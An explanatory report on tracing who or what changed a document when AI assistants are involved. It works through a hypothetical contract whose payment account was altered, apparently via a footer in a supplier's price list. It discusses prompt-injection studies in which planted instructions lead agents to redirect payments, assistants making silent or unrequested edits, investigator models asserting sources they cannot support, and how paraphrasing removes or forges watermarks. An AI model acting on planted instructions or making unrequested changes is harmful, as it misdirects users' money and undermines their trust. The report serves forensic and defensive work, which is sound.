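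Many applications have no log this detailed. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) points out that developers may not foresee which function calls an investigator will need, and that companies also switch off complete logging to save resources or protect privacy. Investigators are usually left with a record of the agent's steps, such as planning, using a tool or recalling a memory. This record can show that the agent recalled a poisoned note, but it may not identify the function call that first let it in.

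### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google splits its records in a somewhat similar way to Microsoft. For an edit made with Gemini in Docs, the investigator would need the side-panel conversation to see the request, the document's history to see the text, and the Gemini and Drive log events to help connect the two.

The coding assistants are closer to OpenClaw. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI normally write session files to hidden folders in the user's home directory (`.claude`, `.codex` and `.gemini`). An examiner can expect to find prompts, tool calls and results there, though the format differs between products and can change with an update.

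Claude Code sessions can also run in Anthropic's cloud. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a "teleport" command that pulls a cloud session and its code branch into the developer's terminal, so the earlier part of a session on a laptop may have happened on another machine. The handbook also describes notes that Claude keeps about a code repository for future sessions, and teams of agents that exchange messages through mailboxes. The notes or messages could contain an instruction that reached the session that made the edit, so the examiner should collect the notes and the other agents' sessions too.

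*Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that ChatGPT chat history and traces of the user's activity can be recovered from a Windows computer even after deletion. If the manager had pasted the clause into ChatGPT and then deleted the chat, the laptop might still hold part of the exchange.

| Product | Where to find the text | Where to find the actions | Likely difficulty |
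|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | User's mailbox, through eDiscovery | Audit log | No old and new text in the audit log |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Vault for the Gemini app; side-panel histories | Gemini and Drive log events | Records in several places |
| Claude Code | Session files on the computer or in the cloud | The same session files | Sessions that move between machines |
| OpenAI Codex | Session files on the computer or in the cloud | The same session files | Commits that often name only the user |
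| ChatGPT apps | OpenAI's servers; traces on the device | Little or nothing on the device | Users can copy text into documents by hand |

A session may be missing because the software failed to save or restore it, rather than because someone deleted it. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) classifies bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and includes such failures among its categories. Another category covers silent or unauthorized actions, so it is worth comparing the transcript with the files even when the transcript looks complete.

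Records from two products may also look more alike than they are. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that a uniform structure does not guarantee the same meaning. In the examples above, Copilot's "Modify" marks a file that Copilot changed in some way, whereas OpenClaw's "edit" gives the exact replacement. Putting both in a timeline column labelled "document changed" would hide that difference.

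The company that runs the assistant may not run the model. In a November notice, Microsoft (2025) warned customers that its audit controls did not cover data that Anthropic's Claude processed for the new Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents. Microsoft has since revised the notice, but for an edit from that period, the investigator may have to ask both companies what records they kept.

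## Tracing a change back to its source

By now the wholesaler may have both versions of the agreement, an audit log and a session transcript. An investigator traces the change by working backwards from the new digits in clause 9 to the earliest record that contains them. Most of this work is searching for exact text, which ordinary software can do and another person can check.

1. Compare the last version without the change to the first version with it. Write down the old text, the new text and the place. List the other differences too, because an assistant that also altered a date in clause 4 may have been making mistakes throughout.
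2. Find the tool call that wrote the new text. It should contain the same string, fall between the two versions in time, and have a result that reports success. If no call matches, somebody may have typed the change by hand, or the transcript may be incomplete.
3. Search everything the assistant had received before that call, including the user's request, for the new text. Keep every hit, however unlikely it looks. Leave out the call's own result and anything later, which may contain the text only because the edit had already happened.
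4. Check which of those records the assistant cited as the basis for the edit, if it cited any. Look for a binding, a stored link showing which record each citation refers to.
5. List the other explanations that fit the same records, and look for evidence that would distinguish them.

An exact search can miss a number that the price list prints as "5883 0162" or splits across two table cells. The investigator should repeat the search with spaces and punctuation removed, and check any images by eye.

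### Literal sources and cited sources

A record that contains the new text is a literal source. If the assistant named that record as its basis, the record is also a cited source. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting as investigators distinguish the two kinds of source.

The researchers used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which AI agents carry out tasks such as paying a bill. In some runs, a document or transaction contained planted instructions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agents had to write a short explanation and a list, called the Basis, of the inputs they relied on. The list identified each input by a local label such as `in-3`.

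Half of the 96 runs had no attack. A fixed rule picked one value that the agent had submitted, such as a payee's account number, from each of the 64 runs that contained a suitable one. The choice did not depend on whether an attack had succeeded.

The study defines the two kinds of source as sets of record addresses:

```
Literal sources:  H(s,a) = { ℓ(e) : e is in E, and s occurs in e }
Cited sources:    J(s,a) = H(s,a) ∩ { m(b) : b is in B }
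```

Here *s* is the value, *a* is the action that used it, and *E* is the set of external records available before that action. The address of record *e* is *ℓ(e)*. *B* is the set of labels in the agent's Basis, and *m* is the binding table, which maps each label to an address. The intersection (∩) keeps only the addresses found in both sets, so a cited source must contain the value and appear in the Basis.

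In one case, an agent opened a bill with the recipient UK12345678901234567890, then sent money to that account. The transfer's Basis was `in-3`. The bill was the only earlier external record with that number, so it was the only literal source. Without the binding table, though, nothing in the evidence connected `in-3` to the bill. The correct answer was that the cited source could not be established, even though a guess that it was the bill would have been right.

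Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the evidence for all 64 cases with and without the binding table. In 28 cases, the cited source depended on the table:

| Reader | Binding table | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answer | Unsupported assertion | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
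| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found the complete set of literal sources in all 64 cases. It then named a cited source in 26 of the 28 cases where it could not check one.

Ordinary accuracy scoring would have hidden this problem because it shows little benefit from restoring the table. Across all 64 cases, restoring the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that the supplied evidence justified, including correct refusals to answer, from 26 to 49.

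A second opinion from another model is a poor safeguard, because both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing labels such as `in-3` with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Even with the original labels and a full table, each reader failed to give the justified answer in 15 of the 64 cases.

A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer every time, so investigators should use one, or search manually, for steps 3 and 4. If they use a model to help write the report, someone should check each source it names against the records. Yun and colleagues withheld the user's request throughout this experiment, yet Luna's output contained nine unsupported assertions about whether the value appeared in it. In the supplier case, this would be like deciding whether the manager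 had asked for the new number without reading the request.

An earlier experiment on the same cases tested whether the agent's own explanation helps readers find literal sources. Adding the explanation and Basis to the tool log reduced Luna's correct answers from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. The differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer the explanation to a search of the log.

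The cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Because the researchers themselves removed the binding tables, the study doesn't show how often real products lose them. The source an agent cites as its basis may not be what influenced it.

### Ranking possible sources

Exact search works well for tracing an account number, but less well when an assistant has paraphrased a clause or when any of fifty retrieved passages could have led it to delete a warranty. Researchers have built tools that rank the likely sources in such cases.

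The right source can depend on the question. If an agent cancels a flight booking, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why, while the booking number came from the customer's first message. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that starts with a specific question from the investigator, such as where the booking number came from. The system writes an alternative action that leaves out the part in question. A small open model compares the real action with the alternative, and the system measures how sensitive the comparison is to each word in the history, giving extra weight to words related to the question. Three small models each produce a ranking, and a fourth chooses among the top candidates if they disagree. The system doesn't need access to the model that took the action.

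To test it, the researchers built A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about recorded agent actions. On the 1,041 questions reserved for the main test, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models they tried. On questions about unsafe actions, including those caused by planted instructions, it scored 94.8% and Sonnet 98.8%. But on questions about where a value in a tool call came from, as with the digits in clause 9, it scored only 36.5%, against Sonnet's 67.7%.

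In 73.3% of those errors, the system picked a later mention of the information. In one example, when an agent found a ZIP code in a customer's order history at step 12 and reused it at step 17, the system named step 17 as the source. Sorting exact matches by time avoids this mistake. Sometimes more than one source is plausible. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's sources for this reason, and Liu and colleagues settled those cases by discussion.

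Two other methods look for the passages that contributed most to an output. *TracLLM* (2025) searches a long context by repeatedly testing how different groups of passages affect the likelihood of the output, which can take several minutes. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that measure how strongly each word it writes draws on each earlier word. It averages only the five highest weights in each passage because the rest are mostly noise. Several copies of a planted instruction can divide the model's attention, so the method repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of the passages.

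In one test of AttnTrace, the researchers inserted an instruction five times into documents averaging about 11,000 words. Of the passages AttnTrace returned, 99% contained planted text, and it found 81% of all such passages in 22 seconds. TracLLM scored 94% and 77% and took 404 seconds. Asking the model to cite its own sources scored only 22% and 17%. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small, which may partly explain the low scores, but an attacker can also plant instructions that make a model cite the wrong text.

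Customers can't see the attention weights of a commercial model such as GPT-5, so AttnTrace uses Llama's instead. This worked in a case where GPT-4o mini had recommended accepting a research paper that contained hidden instructions to review it positively. AttnTrace ranked the passage with those instructions first in a text of more than 18,000 words.

A person still has to check the rankings, because AttnTrace returns five passages by default, however many are relevant. When two planted passages worked together, it found 98% of them, but only 42% of the passages it returned were planted. That share could hardly be higher with two planted passages among five, but an investigator would still have to rule out the other three.

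*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for planted instructions without looking at the assistant's output. It starts with text already known or suspected to contain an attack and splits it into segments wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next. A detector then scans from the beginning, adding segments until it raises an alarm. The method marks the segment that triggered the alarm, removes it and repeats the search. Finally, it looks for data that belongs to the instruction, such as an account number, by checking whether that data makes the following text less likely.

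On AgentDojo's Banking tasks, PromptLocate found 96% of the planted words, and 98% of the words it marked were planted. Removing the marked text cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero. On the Slack tasks, it found only 73% of the planted words, but removing the marked text still cut the success rate from 92% to 5%.

Wang and colleagues point out that PromptLocate, by design, does not work against false information that contains no instruction. A price list with the wrong account number could therefore pass the check and still mislead the assistant.

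### Replay and removal tests

Investigators use a removal test to examine what the assistant would have done without the suspected text. They rerun the task several times with the price list intact and several times with the suspicious line removed. The intact runs are essential because the edit may not recur even when the line is present.

Yun and colleagues reran the only case that met their requirements, twice with the suspected source in place and twice without it. The unauthorized action did not recur in any of the four runs. If they had rerun the case only without the source, the action's absence would have looked like proof that the source had caused it.

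Small differences between the two groups can also be due to chance. Suppose the new number appears in two of five runs with the line and none of five without it. If the line made no difference, both runs with that number would still fall in the group with the line 22% of the time. The test would need many more runs to give a useful answer.

Removing one record at a time can miss a cause when another record contains the same text. In the AttnTrace test with five copies of an instruction, a method that removed one passage at a time found only 13% of the planted passages, because the other copies could still produce the same output. Similarly, if the covering email also contained the new account number, removing the attachment might change nothing. It is better to remove every record that contains the number, then restore them one by one. Investigators can also change the number in one record.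 If the changed number then appears in clause 9, the assistant is copying from that record.

An investigator who reruns the assistant should use the original model version, request, files, memory, tools and permissions, in an isolated copy of the system that cannot send email or make payments. Some of these may be impossible to recover. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not explicitly log which capabilities were available to the agent at a given time, and that file dates give only a partial picture of its memory and workspace. The investigator should list every condition that is missing or different. Even a good rerun shows only what the assistant can do and roughly how often, and the original edit may still have had another cause.

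### How often assistants damage documents by mistake

Model error is the main alternative explanation for a change that might have come from a planted instruction, and several benchmarks have measured it with no attacker present. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville asked 19 models to make a demanding change to a document and then reverse it. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original content. The researchers repeated this with different changes for up to 20 edits, in 52 fields of work.

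The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 3–6% of the content after two edits and an average of 25% after 20. About 80% of the damage came from sudden, large failures, in which a model lost at least 10 percentage points in one round trip. The strongest models mostly corrupted content, whereas weaker ones more often deleted it. Corruption is easier to miss than deletion because a wrong number leaves no gap in the text.

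Unrelated files made the errors worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content after 20 edits with them present and 77.8% without them. The errors were also worse in longer documents. Giving models tools to read and write files did not help, although Laban and colleagues tested only a basic setup. These figures probably overstate the risk of tidying headings, because the tasks involved much heavier restructuring. Models were also improving fast. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7% in the same test.

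In *The Last Mile Is the File*, a newer benchmark that is closer to office work, Wu and Wu (2026) gave the assistants WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex 170 tasks involving Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. On the medium tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly in 49 of 70 outputs, but five of those 49 (10.2%) still failed the checks as a whole. WorkBuddy made every requested change correctly in 45 outputs, and eight of those (17.8%) failed.

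Some failures were minor. In eight easy tasks, Codex corrected the requested cells but made a hidden worksheet visible. Other failures changed the document's meaning. In one, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but omitted the existing condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice.

On the hard tasks, each involving three linked files, no output passed every check. All 49 of Codex's valid outputs, 45 of Doubao's 50 and 34 of WorkBuddy's 46 failed the check on document text that should have stayed the same. The checks were automatic and strict, and Wu and Wu warn that they might reject harmless alternatives. Some outputs were not first attempts. The results show that unrequested changes are common in difficult work, but not how many would matter to a business.

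*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, with examples of code repairs that pass their tests but add behaviour nobody requested. Explicitly telling the model to preserve the rest of the code reduced these extra changes, so an investigator should check whether the manager told the assistant to leave the commercial terms alone. Limits in the software may be more reliable. In *RevGuard* (2026), a system that set in advance what an assistant could change in a particular version let through none of the test faults, while coarse patches let through more than 100 in each test package.

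A mistake in a document is weak evidence that an assistant made it, because people make mistakes too. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave nine people and six AI systems detailed formatting instructions for Word documents. The people got every requested attribute right in 50.0% of tasks, compared with 62.9% for the best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

None of these studies measured how often an assistant replaces one account number with another from an attachment. Their error rates show that a mistake is a realistic explanation for clause 9, but investigators can't use those rates to calculate how likely that explanation is.

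### Solving the supplier case

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant kept a full transcript, with a table showing what each of its input labels meant. The investigator has converted all the times to UTC:

| Time, 2026 | Record | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 16:20 | Supplier's email | Price list attached; its hash matches the file given to the assistant |
| 3 March, 09:05 | Saved draft | Clause 9 has account 20417735 |
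| 3 March, 09:13:48 | Request in transcript | Headings, capitals, numbering and product names; no account number |
| 3 March, 09:13:50 | Input `in-1` | Text of the draft, with 20417735 |
| 3 March, 09:13:51 | Input `in-2` | Text of the price list, including the footer "Payment account for all agreements: 58830162" |
| 3 March, 09:14:02 | Tool call 17 | Replaces 20417735 with 58830162; Basis: `in-2` |
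| 3 March, 09:14:20 | Assistant's summary | Headings, terms and numbering; no mention of clause 9 |
| 3 March, 09:21 | Saved agreement | Clause 9 has account 58830162 |
| 7 April | Supplier's message | The first invoice is unpaid |

Tool call 17 made the change. The versions saved just before and after it contain the old and new account numbers, and the call's text exactly matches the difference between them. The manager's request included no account number and no instruction to update the payment details, and the new number does not appear in the assistant's instructions, memory or earlier messages. The price list is the only literal source, and it is also the cited source because the table binds `in-2` to that file.

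The new number is very unlikely to match one in the price list by chance. If the assistant had made up eight random digits, the probability of matching one particular number would be one in 100 million. Even if the price list also had 250 product codes of the same length, the probability of matching any of the 251 numbers would be only about one in 400,000. The assistant is also unlikely to have garbled the old number, because 20417735 and 58830162 have no digit in common at the same position. Since no other record contains the new number, we can conclude that it came from the price list.

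The match doesn't show why the assistant copied the number. It may have treated the footer as an instruction to use that account in every agreement, or it may have mixed up two pieces of payment information while checking the product names. In both cases, the transcript would contain the same input, the same tool call and the same citation.

The investigator therefore runs the original task 20 times with each of three versions of the price list. The new number appears in clause 9 in six runs with the original footer and in none with the footer removed. If the footer made no difference, all six edits would occur in the runs with the original footer only about 1% of the time. In the third version, the footer contains only "Account: 58830162", and the edit occurs in four runs.

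The third result shows that the assistant can make this edit without being told that the account is for all agreements. It does not rule out an instruction, because the original wording may have influenced the assistant on 3 March. The difference between six and four edits is too small to help, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 36% of the time.

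Other records make the remaining explanations less likely. The sign-in log lists only the manager's usual computer that morning, and the assistant's configuration matches a backup from February. An intruder using that computer could still have made the request, and who wrote the footer is a separate question. The investigator can report that tool call 17 copied the new account number from the price list into clause 9 and that the request did not include this change, but not whether the assistant followed an instruction or made a copying error.

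## What can be learned when only the text survives

In the supplier case, the examiner could answer most of the questions from the transcript. But if a colleague had pasted the agreement into a new document, and the original file, its earlier versions and the assistant's records were all gone, the examiner would have only a few thousand words, of which eight digits are in dispute. The original rsids would be gone too, because pasting replaces them.

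Finding those digits in another surviving document, such as the price list, would still be the best lead. Other methods look for signs of origin in the text itself. Some can provide evidence that a language model wrote a passage, and a few can provide evidence that a particular system did. None of these methods can show whether the change was authorized.

### Writing style

Stylometry, the analysis of authorship from style, compares a disputed text with samples from the people who might have written it. Examiners count features that writers rarely think about, such as common words like "of" and "while", punctuation, sentence lengths and short sequences of letters. These habits depend less on the topic than nouns and verbs do.

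In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a measure called Delta, which researchers still use:

```
Delta(A,B) = (1/n) × Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|
```

Here *n* is the number of common words compared, and *z_i(A)* is how many standard deviations the frequency of word *i* in text A is from its average across the collection. The candidate with the lowest Delta has the most similar style.

The best-known success concerns the *Federalist* papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed 12 of them. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace concluded from the frequencies of common words that Madison had very probably written all 12. Hamilton used "upon" about 15 times per 5,000 words, and Madison used it about once.

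Short texts are harder to attribute. If each use of "upon" is independent, a 2,000-word essay without the word is about 270 times as likely to come from Madison as from Hamilton, but for an 80-word clause without it, the ratio is only 1.25. Counting many different words helps, but a short clause contains few of them. In 2015, after testing the effect of sample size on novels, Maciej Eder put the minimum for reliable attribution at about 5,000 words, although less can be enough for distinctive authors.

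Mosteller and Wallace had just two candidate authors and plenty of undisputed writing by both. Contracts are much harder to attribute by style because lawyers copy clauses from templates, several people revise them, an assistant may imitate the surrounding text, and the account number has no style.

### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors address the broader question of whether any language model wrote the passage. Some are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, while others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. The second kind treats predictable text as a sign of AI writing, so it can wrongly flag contracts written by people, because contracts use so much standard wording.

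*Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) examined the mistakes of two detectors in five languages. The detectors sometimes labelled formal or template-like human writing as AI text, and they had too little evidence to classify very short passages either way. Both problems could affect a detector's result for Clause 9, which is formal and short.

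In earlier tests summarized in *DAMASHA* (2025), detectors performed poorly on text that mixed human and AI writing, especially after subtle revisions. *DETree* (2025) reports that such text has stronger traces of AI than of human writing. If the assistant had polished a paragraph and the manager had then typed the new account number, a detector could correctly find AI writing in the paragraph and lead an examiner to conclude wrongly that the assistant had written the number.

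Newer research tries to measure how much AI was involved in writing a text, rather than whether it was involved at all. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts text into four classes. For its test set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lightly edited human documents sentence by sentence, rewrote them more freely, or continued them from a short opening. A correct "light editing" label would still not distinguish a corrected comma from a replaced account number.

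The error rates of AI-text detectors depend so heavily on length, language and type of writing that no published figure can be applied to a contract clause. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after reporting that it recognized 26% of AI-written text, wrongly flagged 9% of human text and was very unreliable below 1,000 characters. Detectors have changed since then, but short passages that mix human and AI writing remain difficult to classify.

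A detector with a seemingly low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant wrote 3 of an agreement's 60 clauses, and the detector flags 80% of AI clauses and 5% of human ones. On average, it would flag 2.4 AI clauses and 2.9 human ones.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, also treats such detection as immature. Providers may offer tools that recognize their output after its markings have been removed, but the code doesn't accept these tools as a substitute for marking the output.

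### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark is a pattern that software adds while the model is writing. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a simple design called KGW, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, the score is:

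```
z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)
```

A detector that requires a score of 4 would need 129 green tokens in a 200-token text, or about 65%. It would need 40 in a 50-token text, or 80%. A text of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach 4 even if all of them are green.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes as the first such watermark in production, chooses each token by a tournament. The software draws candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities, scores them using a secret key, and advances the winners of each round until one is left. The detector recalculates the scores of the chosen tokens and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce.

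Both watermark designs need several acceptable words to choose from. When a model copies an account number, only one next digit is correct, so there is almost nowhere to put a watermark. Factual answers and code have the same problem.

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three watermarks on 50-token texts. They then had a small model paraphrase the texts and kept only the paraphrases with a similar meaning.

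| Watermark | Marked texts detected before paraphrasing | Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | Detections lost after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

The last column counts paraphrasing attempts, several of which could start from the same text. The SynthID detector returned "uncertain" for the 24 marked texts it missed.

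Tamim and Khan did not test Google's own system, so these figures don't apply to it. They cite a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which SynthID's detection rate was 99.8% on unaltered text, so short texts and the choice of settings probably explain much of the initial failure. The weakness under rewriting is more consistent across studies. In Liang and colleagues' study, the detection rate fell to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and in *VOW* (2026), no watermark tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna.

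When a detector finds a watermark, the result can be more specific than "AI wrote this" because the watermark matches a particular key. But the match doesn't prove that the key's owner generated the text. As Tamim and Khan point out, a model trained on another model's output can inherit its watermark, and an attacker can forge one. The watermarks that best survive editing are also easier to forge.

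European law will make watermarks more common, though perhaps not in the edits that matter here. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, according to the European Commission, to older ones since 2 December. Companies that sign the code must watermark ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. But the European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exempt source code, short sequences of numbers or letters, and standard editing such as grammar and formatting. The manager's tidy-up would mostly fall under the exemption for standard editing, and the account number is a short sequence of digits.

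An examiner who suspects a particular assistant should still ask its provider for a check. Under the code, the provider must offer a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the submitted text. Providers may restrict watermark checks on ordinary text to verified experts. The code's examples include police, journalists and researchers, but not a company's private examiner. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that checkers currently have to try each provider's detector in turn (IPTC, 2026). The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a common way to direct these requests.

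### Tracing segments to agents

When a system divides a task among several agents, an investigator may want to know which one wrote a faulty paragraph. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for this purpose called Implicit Execution Tracing. Each agent has its own secret key, and an auditor keeps a registry of all the keys.

Before an agent chooses a token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's identity and the preceding text. It slightly raises or lowers the tokens' scores in a pattern specific to that agent, then restores the original order. The auditor later needs only the final text and the registry. For each agent *a*, the auditor calculates how well each token fits the agent's pattern, *x_j(a)*, and averages the results over a window of *w* tokens:

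```
f(t,a) = (1/w) × Σ x_j(a),   from j = t to t+w−1
```

As the window moves through the text, a change in the agent with the strongest signal suggests a boundary between segments. The auditor then assigns each segment to the agent whose signal is strongest there. A window of 64 tokens worked best. Shorter windows gave noisier scores, and much longer ones blurred the boundaries.

In tests with four to six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, the method assigned 81.8–86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Giving each agent a separate KGW key achieved 78.6–82.7%, so most of the benefit comes from having separate keys. GPT-5 mini, which guessed from the text without keys, never exceeded 33%. The watermark had no clear effect on the model's accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

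Knowing who wrote each segment helped less in finding the cause of a failure. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, existing methods identified the agent at fault at most 4.2% of the time. Using the recovered names raised this to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 33–54% on the intact transcripts. The order of segments in the final text also doesn't show which agents messaged each other.

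Light changes did little damage. Token accuracy fell by 0.6% when a quarter of the text was cut off, by 2.4% after translation into French and back, by 5.3% after translation into Chinese and back, and by 5.6% when a tenth of the segments were replaced with unmarked text. In these tests, the auditor already knew the true boundaries, and nobody was trying to defeat the method. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually weakens the signal.

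The method does not cover deliberate removal or forgery. It assumes that every agent applies its own key honestly, so an attacker's agent could leave the signal out. Someone who stole a key could presumably write text that the auditor would attribute to another agent.

The method would also work poorly on the supplier agreement. Eight digits make up only a few tokens in a 64-token window, and the words around them came from people or templates. The published formulas assign every segment to one of the registered agents and have no label for a human author. An auditor would need to add a minimum score, or the method could attribute the manager's own sentences to an agent.

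### Signed content credentials

Content Credentials is a standard for attaching a signed record to content, developed by the non-profit Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, each record, called a manifest, contains assertions about the content and a hash of it. Software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it.

The assertions can record that someone created, edited or translated a file, which tool they used, when, and whether AI was involved. A manifest for the agreement might therefore record that an assistant had edited it on 3 March, without giving the old and new account numbers. A valid signature doesn't make the assertions true, either. C2PA (2025) explains that Content Credentials don't show whether the recorded history is true, and that it may also lack edits made with other software.

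C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists PDF and common Office formats as covered by version 2.4 of the standard. But the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats* doesn't list .docx or .txt for the open-source toolkit it describes, which can read manifests in PDFs but not write them. Other software may do more, so an examiner should check the file before assuming it has no manifest.

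Plain text has no separate place for metadata, so C2PA's method hides the manifest in the text itself. It encodes the data using a set of 256 invisible characters, called variation selectors, which normally specify how the preceding character should look. *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a library that implements the method, explains that the manifest can survive copying and pasting, but that the C2PA standard recommends the method only where no other is feasible. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for encoding characters.

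Anyone can delete the invisible characters without changing a visible word. If a colleague copied only clause 9, the manifest might not be copied with it, and if it were, its hash would no longer match the shorter text. Taking a screenshot or exporting a file through software that drops metadata also removes the manifest. A checker then reports that it found no credentials, as it does for a file that never had any, so a missing manifest is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

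A removed manifest can sometimes be recovered, because C2PA allows software to keep a manifest in a separate repository, and a surviving watermark can lead back to it. An examiner should ask the tool's maker whether it kept such a copy.

### Origin and permission

At best, an examiner would have an intact manifest, with a trusted signature, showing that the wholesaler's assistant had generated clause 9. The text and the manifest could still be identical whether the finance department had approved the new account by telephone that morning or nobody had approved it.

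European marking rules deliberately exclude the creator's identity. The European Commission's guidelines say that marking focuses on the artificial origin of content, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A compliant mark would therefore not identify the manager, let alone show what the manager was allowed to change.

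Evidence that a person wrote the text doesn't show whether the change was authorized either, because an intruder could have typed the number by hand. To find out, the examiner has to look beyond the text, starting with the finance department's emails and call records and the company's rules on who may change bank details.

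## Deciding which person is responsible

Investigators may know where an edit came from and that nobody approved it, but still disagree about who was behind it. In the supplier case, the log lists the purchasing manager's account, but the manager can reply that an intruder used the account or that the software made the change by itself. People accused of forging ordinary files gave the same two answers long before AI assistants existed. Mellor (2024), in *COPA v Wright Judgment*, dealt with both at length after a trial in London about who invented Bitcoin.

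### A drive from 2007 with edits from 2023

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous author of the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court to declare that he was not. Wright relied on notes and drafts that supposedly predated the paper.

COPA served the first report of its forensic expert, Madden, on 1 September 2023. In it, Madden found many of the documents inauthentic. The report had about 970 pages with its appendices, according to the High Court of Justice's *Service of Madden1, and further applications*. Later that month, Wright said he had found an old Samsung drive in a drawer. It contained an image of a computer from his time at the accounting firm BDO. He dated the image to 31 October 2007 and said he had not edited it since. He put forward 97 new documents,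 most of them from this image.

The High Court of Justice's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), the appendix to the judgment, sets out the evidence file by file. Windows records the security ID (SID) of the user account that creates a file. Over 99% of the user's documents in the image, more than 165,000 files, had the SID from the original computer. Another 71 had a different SID, including every new document that supported Wright's claim.

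The files were dated 2007 because someone had set the computer's clock back to 31 October 2007. But the image also contained transaction logs, which the original computer's Windows XP did not produce, and these showed extensive editing on 17 September 2023. Object IDs, another hidden label that Windows adds during some file operations, showed further sessions on 18 and 19 September, and all the September labels had the second SID. The experts for both sides agreed that a user, not an automatic process, had done this editing.

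Madden also recovered deleted copies of the image, which were 99.5% identical to the one Wright had disclosed. The differences were the new documents and earlier drafts of them, so he could see which way the text had changed. "The original Bitcoin white paper" had become "the proposed timecoin system". Question marks had replaced the dates of articles from 2016 and 2017, and a mention of the Data Protection Act 2018 had become a general phrase about data protection law. One deleted draft began, "Certainly, here's the LaTeX code for Section 7", in the style of a ChatGPT reply, and that code was still in the disclosed paper, which was supposedly from 2007.

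A SID identifies an account but not the person using it, so COPA needed other evidence to connect the editing to Wright. He had said that he alone had handled the drive that month and that encryption kept everyone else from reading it. Recovered drafts contained the names "CSW" and "Craig S Wright", along with traces of Grammarly, the dictation software Dragon and the reference manager Zotero, all of which he used. An earlier version of one handwritten note came from a scanner model first produced in 2015. Wright had used the same scanner for a witness statement in December 2023. He did not let the experts inspect the computer connected with the second SID.

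### The Grammarly timestamps

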